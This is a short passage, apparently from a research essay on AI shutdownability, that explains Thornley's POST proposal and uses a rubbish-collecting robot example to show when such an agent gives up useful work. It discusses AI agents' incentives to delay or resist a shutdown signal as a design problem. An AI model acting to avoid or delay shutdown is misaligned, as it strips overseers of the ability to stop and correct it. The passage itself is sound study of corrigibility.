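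That defends the agent's consistency, but its owners may still prefer the longer run. How much they lose depends on what counts as shutdown. Thornley defines it as receiving a particular signal, so an agent with POST can still try to avoid breaking down. For example, a rubbish-collecting robot might have a 50% chance of surviving if it crosses a busy road at once, and lose one step of work if it waits. Over four steps, crossing yields an average of two steps of work and waiting yields three, so the robot waits. An agent with POST gives up useful work only where it could have done more by delaying the shutdown signal.
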